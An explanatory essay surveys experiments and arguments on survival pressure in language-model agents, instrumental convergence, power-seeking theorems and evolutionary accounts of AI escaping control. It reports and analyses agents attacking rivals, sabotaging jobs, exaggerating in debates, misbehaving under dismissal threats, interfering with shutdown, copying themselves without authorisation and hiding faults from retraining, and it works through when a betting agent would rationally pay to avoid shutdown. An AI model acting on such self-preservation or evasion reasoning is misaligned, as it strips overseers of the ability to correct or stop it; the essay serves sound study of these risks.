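The prompts told all the agents that survival was their main motivation. One version added "Your goal is to maximize your own energy". In the other, the goal was to maximize the total energy of all the agents.

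| Model | Days active, own-energy goal | Days active, group goal | Actions spent donating, group goal | Energy earned per unit spent, group goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% | 0.36 |

No agent donated energy under the own-energy goal. Under the group goal, Gemma spent 29% of its actions donating and ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which never happened to it under the own-energy goal. The energy rule was the same in both versions, so the change in the goal explains why agents began giving energy away, even at the risk of shutting down.

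But the donations served the group's goal badly. Donations move energy without creating any, and nearly all of these went to the two largest models, which earned back less than half of what they spent. At its average rate, Qwen3.5-9B would turn a gift of 100 energy into about 36. An agent trying to maximise the group's total should usually have left the large models switched off. Hansen and colleagues think the donors were trying to preserve the group's capacity to earn. If so, the donors, like the football bettors in KellyBench, pursued their goal with poor estimates of what would achieve it.

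### With most of the danger removed

Hansen and colleagues also ran a version without the size penalty, in which every model used 15 energy per 1,000 tokens. No agent ran out of energy under either goal, and none donated. The agents still attempted jobs in at least 97% of their decisions.

In the original version, the two largest models were in the most danger, yet under the own-energy goal they attempted jobs in only 90% and 86% of their decisions and stayed idle in the rest. Idling can be sensible for an agent close to zero energy, because a failed attempt can use up far more than the 10 energy that idling uses. But it is the opposite of what one would expect if danger made agents work.

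This does not isolate the effect of survival pressure, because cheaper tokens also made the jobs more profitable, and the prompts still included an instruction to survive and an explanation of what would happen at a zero balance. A better test would leave token prices unchanged and let agents continue with a negative balance.

The jobs also gave agents a reason to think about their rivals, because agents who correctly answered the same question split the reward, much as winning bettors split a pool. Each agent could see the others' energy and their five most recent actions. Under the own-energy goal, agents clashed over a job 12.8 times per run in the original version and 19.2 times without the size penalty. Hansen and colleagues suggest that avoiding clashes matters less to agents with plenty of energy. But without the penalty, all five agents were active throughout, so about twice as many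 pairs could clash, while the number of clashes rose by only half. Deleting the record of earlier days had no strong effect on clashes, which suggests that the agents made little use of their rivals' habits.

In another version, an agent could use 10 energy to make a job worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times across all the runs, and only under the own-energy goal. Sabotage used up the agent's turn and added nothing to its own energy, so an agent with that goal had little reason to do it. An agent that had to finish ahead of its rivals to stay in operation, as in some of the vending games, would have had more reason. The agents were more willing to be selfish when they gave up nothing by it. Under the own-energy goal, they more often recommended the same job to several rivals, who would then have to share the reward.

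### Agents with rules but no stated goal

Hansen and colleagues told their agents to survive, which made survival another assigned goal, much like a homeostatic reward for a robot. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, omitted that instruction. They adapted Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Their prompt listed the rules: moving uses 2 energy, a food source gives 50, and an agent whose energy falls below zero dies. Agents could also reproduce, share energy, or "attack and kill" a neighbour and take its energy. In the basic simulation, the prompt gave them no goal.

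The models foraged anyway, and GPT-4.1 built up nearly 3,000 energy in 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami think models absorb survival-oriented reasoning from human writing, which is close to what Drexler calls the mimicry channel. The prompt probably helped too, because a list of rules about energy and death reads like the rules of a game whose object is to stay alive, and a model can infer that goal without being told.

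An inferred goal may also be easier to satisfy than an assigned one such as "make this grow", which has no point at which a betting agent has enough. In a world with two rich patches of food, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini largely stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

In a harsher test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They then repeated the test after adding one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

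| Model | Trials with an attack | With the extra sentence | Trials with sharing | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |

Three other OpenAI models never attacked, with or without the extra sentence. All the agents faced the same shortage, but GPT-4o usually attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away, so survival pressure did not determine the agents' strategy. The difference most likely comes from how the companies trained their models.

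Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's change as a possible sign of genuine survival instinct, since it attacked less when the prompt called the situation a game. But only the description changed, while the agents had the same energy and faced the same death in both versions. The result is therefore at least as good evidence that GPT-4o was responding to the kind of story it seemed to be in. The figures also seem to come from only six trials per version. If calling the situation a game had no effect, a change from five attacks in six to one in six, or a larger one, would still happen by chance about 8% of the time.

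Another experiment put an assigned task in conflict with survival. The researchers instructed an agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. The researchers then put a poison zone on the path and warned that an agent stepping on it "will die soon". Compliance fell from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the more capable models tested.

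The agents that turned back may have been protecting themselves, but they may also have concluded that the task was impossible, since a dead agent can't collect treasure. Researchers could test this by guaranteeing in the prompt that the agent would live long enough to collect the treasure and die afterwards. If agents still turned back, it would be hard to argue that they did so because they thought the task was impossible.

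### More and less danger

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) looked for a level of pressure at which agents perform best. The title refers to a psychological law, based on 1908 experiments with mice, that performance is best at a moderate level of stress. Pasichnyk's Survival Arena put 16 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a small grid, where each had to consume food every turn or die. They could gather food, trade, fight, rest or train. The prompt described the setting as a survival arena but gave no advice about how to behave.

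| Upkeep per turn | Turns played | Attacks | Completed trades | Trades per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 76 | 11 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 60 | 63 | 12 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 60 | 61 | 29 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 58 | 39 | 16 | 5.2 |
| 7 | 20 | 19 | 8 | 4.0 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under medium pressure. Cooperation declines at high upkeep partly because dead agents can't trade. Counted per action, trade was still more than twice as common at the highest upkeep as at the lowest.

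The peak is uncertain because it rests on a single run. Pasichnyk repeated only the lowest level, where the second run produced 12 trades. But two runs of an earlier version of the arena, also with an upkeep of 2, produced 37 and 4 trades. With that much variation, one run with 29 trades is weak evidence that trade peaks at an upkeep of 5. More trade also does not necessarily mean more effort, since an agent that gathers enough food for itself may not need to trade.

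Another run replaced most of the danger of starving with competition to reproduce. Eight agents could propose to have offspring, and eight others could accept or refuse. The agents made no attacks, compared with 76 in the survival run with the same upkeep. The grid, available actions and game length also differed, so the change of pressure may not explain the lack of attacks.

### Debaters under threat of removal

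Pressure can also distract an agent from its task. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discussed questions over several rounds. In the ordinary version, they just worked on the question. In the competitive version, the prompt said that there could be only one winner and the loser would "be removed from the platform". It also said that completing the task came first.

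| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult factual questions, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Open research questions, factual reliability | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Persuasive essays, factual reliability | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The agents exaggerated the value of their own proposals, used more alarming language and criticised one another more. In the persuasion task, the share of debates that drifted off topic rose from 14.7% to 80.7%. Accuracy on factual questions fell slightly, and hardly at all when ten models took part. The damage was greatest on questions with no definite answer, where a confident tone could pass for quality. A betting agent gets a definite result after every race, so boasting would not help it, though it might still boast in its reports to its owner.

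The competitive prompt introduced both a threat of removal and a contest with one winner, so either could have caused the change. After the debates, Ma and colleagues also told each model that it had lost and would be removed, and asked whether it accepted the outcome. The models accepted it at least 98% of the time. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence, but these don't suggest that fear of removal had affected how the models debated.

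### Threats and bonuses in ordinary prompts

An owner who wants more effort from an agent is more likely to add a line to the prompt than to build a simulated world. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested lines about payment on 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a table. One prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, another said there would be no payment, and a third didn't mention money. Two more repeated the paid and unpaid versions but told the model it was a human participant. Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% under all five prompts.

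Belotti and colleagues explain this by saying that a model cannot adjust its effort and always works at its maximum. That claim is too strong, because a model can write more or less reasoning before it answers, and an agent can make 50 tool requests or 500. Their tasks left little room for either, because each was a single question with a limit of 2,048 tokens. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), one small model, Mistral 7B, wrote answers about 4% longer when the prompt threatened a loss of money, but the answers scored no higher. Promising it money slightly lowered its scores.

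A threat can even make a model less likely to do what its owner wants. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) had three models label short texts about people, using only what each text said. Some texts named a celebrity but gave no occupation, so the right label was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation from memory 17.0% of the time. When the prompt added that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project, this rose to 25.7%. A promised bonus for specific labels raised it to 29.3%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed on this measure.

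Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Luna's extra labels were true of the celebrity, but the texts didn't support them. The threat may have led the model to judge accuracy by facts about the celebrity, when the task was to report what the texts said. A betting agent under threat could make a similar mistake by betting to look decisive when it has no edge and should abstain.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) offers a reason why many such lines have no effect. In its tests, incentives that only restated the agent's existing objective made little difference, unlike those that changed the task's payoffs. If an agent's goal is already to make money, telling it that it will be judged on profit adds almost no information.

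Evidence on threats of termination is mixed. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models computing tasks that could be completed by an official procedure or by a shortcut that was usually forbidden. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points, but saying that success was critical had no comparable effect. By contrast, *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent managing a company's financial files that normally behaved well but resorted to misconduct when threatened with dismissal if the company kept losing money. Threatening a betting agent may therefore lead it to give false accounts instead of improving its bets.

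Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SurvAIval* that earlier studies of deletion threats used different models, settings and measures, which makes it hard to tell why their results disagree.

### Why the danger has to be in the text

In all these experiments, the danger affected the models only through text, because a model whose parameters stay fixed has no other way to detect it. An owner's secret plan to delete a losing agent can't affect the agent's bets. A false threat should work as well as a true one if the agent can't check it, just as the light made well-fed mice eat.

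A threat in a prompt shows how much the owner cares. It may also suggest that ordinary limits no longer apply and bring to mind stories about characters fighting for their lives. Any of these could change an agent's behaviour even if the model attached no value to its own survival.

These studies are also limited by the models they tested. The Energy Society used models small enough to run locally, while the Sugarscape and Survival Arena studies used models that companies have since replaced. Wang and Song's experiment used some of the most recent models among the experiments above, and two of the three it tested hardly responded to the threat. But it covered only one task, which gave the models no chance to do extra research.

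### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares the same agent on the same betting task with and without something to lose. To do so, researchers could give an agent $1,000 and ten years of race results, and instruct it to make the money grow at the fastest average rate. They would also put records of rivals' bets in its files without mentioning those records in the prompt. They would then vary whether the agent really faced deletion and whether the prompt included a warning about deletion.

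| | Prompt announces deletion | Prompt doesn't mention deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion can really follow | True threat | Hidden danger |
| No deletion follows | False threat | Ordinary task |

The top row would require real deletion. Erasing a commercial agent's notes leaves the model running for other users, so the researchers should train their own copies of a downloadable model and destroy each copy when its agent loses.

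Within a single run, the two rows should give the same results, apart from chance, because the agent can't tell which row it is in. If the results differed, the researchers should check whether something, such as a file, revealed which threats were real. The useful comparison is between the columns, but it needs two more prompts to rule out other explanations. One would tell the agent that the result matters greatly to the owner but that the agent will keep running whatever happens. The other would tell it that an unrelated program will be deleted if the agent does badly. In SurvAIval, Zhang and colleagues similarly keep a decision the same and change who suffers the consequences. If the agent worked harder only when its own operation was at risk, that would be evidence that the threat to its survival affected its behaviour, beyond any effect of the prompt sounding serious.

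The rule for deletion matters as well. "Finish above $1,050 or be deleted" would make risky bets sensible, just as a shortage of food can for a bird, so the agent might bet differently without trying any harder. The researchers could avoid this by setting

chance of deletion = 50% − 25% × log₂(final bankroll / starting bankroll).

An agent that doubled its money would face a 25% chance of deletion, and one that halved it would face 75%. As long as the bankroll ends between a quarter and four times its starting value, the bets that minimise the average chance of deletion also maximise the growth rate, so the threat would not change which bets are best.

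Profit would be a poor measure of the result because luck affects it so much. If returns varied as widely as those of the two best models in KellyBench, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take about 120 runs per condition, which would cost about $240,000 at $2,000 a run. It would be cheaper to count how many past races the agent examined, check whether it opened the file on its rivals, and compare its probabilities with the race results. These measures would also distinguish more work from better work, and Mistral's longer answers show that the two are not the same.

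A danger hidden from the agents could still have an effect over many runs, through selection. Suppose researchers started with agents that differed slightly, deleted the ones that lost money and copied the rest. After enough rounds, most of the remaining agents might study their rivals, even if no prompt had mentioned deletion. But the same thing would happen if the researchers left the losers running and didn't copy them, because selection depends only on which agents get copied.

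## Whether agents come to protect themselves unasked

Agents in the simulated societies were told about energy or death in their prompts. But an agent that started with nothing to lose could also come to protect itself without being told anything about its survival. It might work out that it has to keep running to finish its task. Or it might descend from many generations of agents in which only those that kept themselves running left copies.

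### Staying on to finish the job

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless somebody counteracts that tendency. His talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very badly by its own standard. Omohundro therefore expects it to resist being unplugged and to copy itself to other machines, even if it has no fear of death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same argument in the line "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*.

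Bostrom turned the idea into two general theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, and a system can use that skill to count grains of sand as easily as to cure diseases. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

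If the orthogonality thesis is right, a very capable agent could have the final goal of growing a bankroll and place no value on itself. The thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom adds that giving a system a chosen goal may still be hard in practice.

Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. Filing a tax return helps people with many of their goals, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do it. An agent that protects itself because doing so helps with its goals should stop as soon as it no longer helps.

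### A delivery robot and its twin

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel worth $50 to its owner and has a 20% chance of running out of battery on the way. A detour to a charger would remove the risk but cost something in lost time. If V is the value of the delivery and c is the cost of the detour, the robot can expect 0.8V without the detour and V − c with it. It should therefore recharge if

c < 0.2V,

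which here means that the detour costs less than $10. Unlike the robot with a homeostatic reward, this one earns nothing for being charged, but it still has a reason to protect its battery.

If a twin robot would collect the parcel and deliver it just as well should the first robot stop, the first robot has no reason to spend anything on recharging, because the parcel arrives either way. If the twin succeeds only with probability r, the limit on that spending becomes 0.2 × (1 − r) × V.

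| Situation | Most the robot should spend on recharging |
|---|---|
| No twin | $10 |
| Twin that succeeds 90% of the time | $1 |
| Twin that always succeeds | $0 |
| No twin, and 49 more parcels to deliver later | $500 |

The last row assumes that a flat battery would permanently disable the robot and that the later deliveries carry no risk. A long list of future tasks can make an agent protect itself very carefully even though it doesn't value its own existence. But its reason for doing so always depends on what would happen to the tasks without it. A crow's hunger is different, because the crow stays hungry if another crow eats the berries.

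An agent's goal can even give it a reason to destroy itself. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* says that if two AIs have the same goal, the weaker one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take over. Bostrom thinks that software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy. It has more reason to preserve its goal, since a copy with a different goal would not finish the work.

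### What shutdown would cost a betting agent

The agent that knew the crowd was underrating the favourite, in a pool without takeout, grew its money at a rate of 0.0084 a race. With 100 races left, continuing to bet would multiply its bankroll by about e^0.84, or 2.3. If the agent maximises its growth rate, it should be willing to give up as much as 57% of its money to prevent an otherwise certain shutdown, for example by paying an overdue server bill. With ten races left, it should give up no more than 8%.

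An agent without an edge should give up no expected winnings by being shut down. If it would otherwise have to keep betting, as the agents in KellyBench did, shutdown would on average leave its owner with more money. An agent that wanted the bankroll to grow and knew how badly it was doing would then have a reason to welcome shutdown.

The same arithmetic applies to replacing an agent. An agent that put the favourite's chance too high, at 88%, had a growth rate of 0.0044, which would typically turn $1,000 into about $1,550 over 100 races. A successor that knew the true chance would typically end with about $2,320. If the first agent's goal is a larger bankroll, it should hand over the account. But it would need to recognise that the other agent was better, and the football bettors were poor judges of their own estimates.

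All this assumes that growing the bankroll is the agent's final goal. If the agent grows the bankroll only because its owner asked it to, an order to stop removes its reason to continue. Two agents could therefore place identical bets all season and react differently when the owner decides to close the account.

### The theorem about most reward functions

Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments informally. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the claim for Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of an agent that moves between states and receives rewards. In these models, the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

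A small example shows how the proof works. An agent in a hallway can enter the left room, enter the right room or shut down, and its choice is permanent. One outcome gives 3 points per step, another gives 2 and the last gives 1. There are six ways to assign the points, and shutdown is best in only two of them. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and the left room turns every assignment where shutdown is best into one where the left room is best, and the same is true of the right room. With nine rooms, shutdown would be best in only a tenth of the assignments.

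Turner and colleagues proved that symmetries of this kind are enough to make optimal policies tend to keep options open, and that many environments in which an agent can be shut down have these symmetries. Here "tend" means that an action is optimal for most reward functions, so the theorem is about possible goals rather than actual agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that we therefore can't infer from such results what any particular agent will do.

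That limits what the theorem implies about a betting agent, because owners don't choose its goal at random. An owner could give it a goal that favours stopping, such as "place ten bets, report the result and shut down". But the owner would have to do this deliberately because, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains, shutdown is usually a single state that an agent never leaves, so only a very particular reward function makes an agent choose it.

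The other condition is that the agent's policy is optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents, but they poorly describe a model that sends the same broken command 50 times in a row. *The Veto Variable* describes later work that relaxes this condition, including an extension to a broader class of decision rules and a 2023 result by Krakovna and Kramár. They argue that an agent that has learned one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner has also argued that trained systems do not generally optimise reward, and *The Veto Variable* describes it as an open question whether today's leading models represent shutdown as a cost.

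Even an agent that prefers to stay on may do very little to ensure it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when agents value future rewards almost as much as present ones, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that they don't argue for this at any length. The objection is fair, because an agent can avoid shutdown in ways that harm nobody. The delivery robot has a reason to make a $9 detour, but it would need further reasons to take another robot's battery.

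### Chess computers and language models

*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* uses chess to argue against Omohundro. People have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and the machines now far outclass any grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. Boudry concludes that greater ability doesn't bring a desire for self-preservation, which must come from either a programmer or thousands of generations of blind selection.

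Chess computers are strong evidence that ability alone doesn't produce self-protection. They are weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, which assumes a system that can predict what its actions will do in the world. A chess program considers only positions on a board, and no move can stop someone from unplugging it. A language-model agent can read a message about a planned shutdown, infer that it would interrupt its task, and use its tools to try to prevent the shutdown.

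A model could write a good essay on why a betting agent should avoid shutdown and then accept its own shutdown without protest. This is why Drexler limits the argument to systems that act on final goals. Researchers have found that some models interfere with shutdown to finish a task, so some of today's systems do at times act on such reasoning or imitate it. But if the task explains the interference, it is no more evidence that the model has a stake in its own survival than the robot's detour to the charger was.

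Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered several challenges to the theory, including the possibility of objective moral truths and the messiness of human motivation. He found both of the theory's cornerstones open to criticism, but the criticisms far from conclusive. The betting agent's case needs only the narrower conclusion that a goal can give an agent a reason to keep operating. The strength of that reason depends on the agent's edge, the number of races left and who would take over.

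### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will become selfish through evolution, whatever they can work out about their goals. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out his argument before disputing it. It relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
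2. Some kinds survive and reproduce more than others.
3. Offspring resemble their parents.

The conditions do not mention genes or living bodies, and AI systems meet them, because there are many different systems, companies copy some more than others, and new versions keep much of the old ones. Hendrycks adds that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and that altruism evolves only in special circumstances that are unlikely to apply to advanced AI. He therefore expects competition between companies and between countries to favour AI systems that deceive people, seek power and resist control.

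Suppose a betting firm runs 20 agents and each year replaces the ones that are easiest to replace. An agent whose records only it can interpret would last longer than one with tidy files, and the firm might build new agents from its code. After some years, many of the agents could be hard to remove, although nobody had wanted that and no agent had planned it.

### The reply from domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, but breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks moves from a broad meaning of "natural selection", which includes breeding, to a narrower one in which nobody guides the process. His evidence about selfish animals comes mostly from unguided selection.

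They use the usual biological test for domestication, whether people control reproduction, and by that test AI systems are domesticated. Engineers decided what to build and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. The engineers could also borrow ideas from any other system, which makes the lines of descent more tangled than an animal's family tree.

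A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich mention fighting dogs, and they note that a military could breed AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. The betting firm that accidentally kept its least replaceable agents would also be breeding them, through what Darwin called "unconscious selection".

Hendrycks could answer that commercial pressure leaves AI developers little choice. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines competed fiercely and flying became safer. Poor safety could hurt an airline's business. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, contributed to its bankruptcy. But passengers can see that a plane has crashed, and regulators understand how planes fail. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings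 are opaque.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an agent that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They reply that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so the argument comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain. That reply works if selection is the only possible source of self-protection. But they deliberately leave instrumental convergence out of their paper, and it could give an agent another reason to hide something. An agent might hide a fault because retraining would interfere with its present task. If developers then selected the agents that seemed to have no faults, they could end up favouring those best at hiding them.

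### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry addressed the question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They call AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution "evolvable AI". Their abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

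This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral, but the three researchers are less confident that breeding will keep AI under control. They argue that AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system escape, whereas animal breeders selected for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape. They also warn that a system need not be highly intelligent to be dangerous, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. The rabies virus, for example, manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

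They add that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 1% of a population of agents can sometimes evade shutdown. Each round, an operator shuts down 90% of the ordinary agents but only 50% of the evasive ones, and the survivors copy themselves until the population returns to its original size.

| Rounds of shutdown | Share of agents that are evasive |
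|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 4 | 86% |

Evasiveness can spread in this example without any agent wanting to survive, but the survivors do have to copy themselves. It would not spread this way if the operator made all the new copies from an ordinary agent kept in storage.

The two sides disagree about how close current methods come to an ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think methods like this are moving toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents are chosen for further modification. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also see something more like ecology in models that anyone can download and modify. Boudry compares the people who modify them to the thousands of farmers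 who shaped medieval crops, because both are many breeders with different tastes.

Boudry's description fits better as long as people do the choosing. But many breeders can't easily agree to stop, and any one of them could release an agent that copies itself. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone wants them to. He expects a long contest between attack and defence, like the one with computer viruses, rather than the end of the world.

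### The exchange of July 2026

In July, PNAS published a short version of Boudry's case as a commentary. He called the three researchers' view of how close the danger is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited studies in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. Given what is at stake, they want regulators to act before the danger is obvious.

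Boudry responded that breeders had always worked from outward traits, since they knew nothing about genetics until recently. That is true, but misjudging a dog was much less dangerous than what the three researchers have in mind. Boudry also objected that extreme precaution does harm of its own, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of more harmful fossil fuels.

The copying studies are the most important new evidence in the exchange. They show that some systems can already copy themselves, which is one requirement for feral evolution. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. For selection to begin, the copies would also have to pass on differences that affect how many further copies they make.

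Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the breeder and ecosystem categories without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. For a betting agent, that would mean checking whether it can rent servers, start copies of itself and pass on its notes.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

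Suppose a betting agent keeps its winnings and uses them to pay for the computing it runs on. If it started with $1,000, paid $10 a day and never bet, it would run out of money after 100 days. The agent is under survival pressure even if nothing in its prompt or training makes it respond to that pressure.

The agents that last would be the ones whose winnings cover their costs, and these agents are not always the best bettors. A run in KellyBench costs $2,000, so an agent that made 5% in a season would need a bankroll of $40,000 to cover it. A cheaper agent with a smaller edge might easily last longer.

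Luck would also let many poor bettors survive. Suppose 10% of the agents are skilled and win 60% of their even-money bets, the rest win half of theirs, and an agent can pay its bills only if it wins at least six of its first ten. About 63% of the skilled agents and 38% of the others will survive, so skilled agents make up only 16% of the survivors. If the survivors are copied and the test repeated, skilled agents become a majority, at about 60%, after the fifth round.

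Rivals would add to the pressure because, as Omohundro pointed out in his talk, they can profit by finding and exploiting an agent's irrationality. An agent that gives the favourite a 60% chance of winning and the outsider 50% would think it fair to pay 60 cents and 50 cents for tickets that each pay $1 if that horse wins. A rival could sell it both tickets for $1.10 and pay out at most $1. Bostrom notes that such inconsistencies do little harm if an agent never meets a clever bookmaker, but an agent in a betting market probably would meet one. Selection would therefore favour agents that avoid such errors and exploit them in others.

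In Tierra, a digital world that Boudry describes, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, parasites, parasites of those parasites, and forms of deception evolved, although nobody had assigned the programs a goal of exploiting one another. The programs placed no bets, were far simpler than language-model agents, and ran in a sealed environment.

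Whether betting agents come to protect themselves depends largely on who copies them. If the owner reviews the accounts each month and copies the highest-earning agents, the owner is acting as a breeder, and selection favours agents that make money for the owner. Boudry and Friederich warn against letting AI systems copy themselves and compete for resources such as computing time and money.

Suppose two agents each earn $100 a month after costs. One sends all of it to its owner. The other sends half and spends the other $50 on starting a copy of itself, and each copy does the same. If the pool is large enough to absorb their bets, after ten months there will be 1,024 agents of the second kind and still only one of the first. A variant that sent the owner nothing could start two copies a month and would soon outnumber both. Selection of this kind would produce agents that are very good at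 staying in business but no longer pursue the goal their owner assigned.
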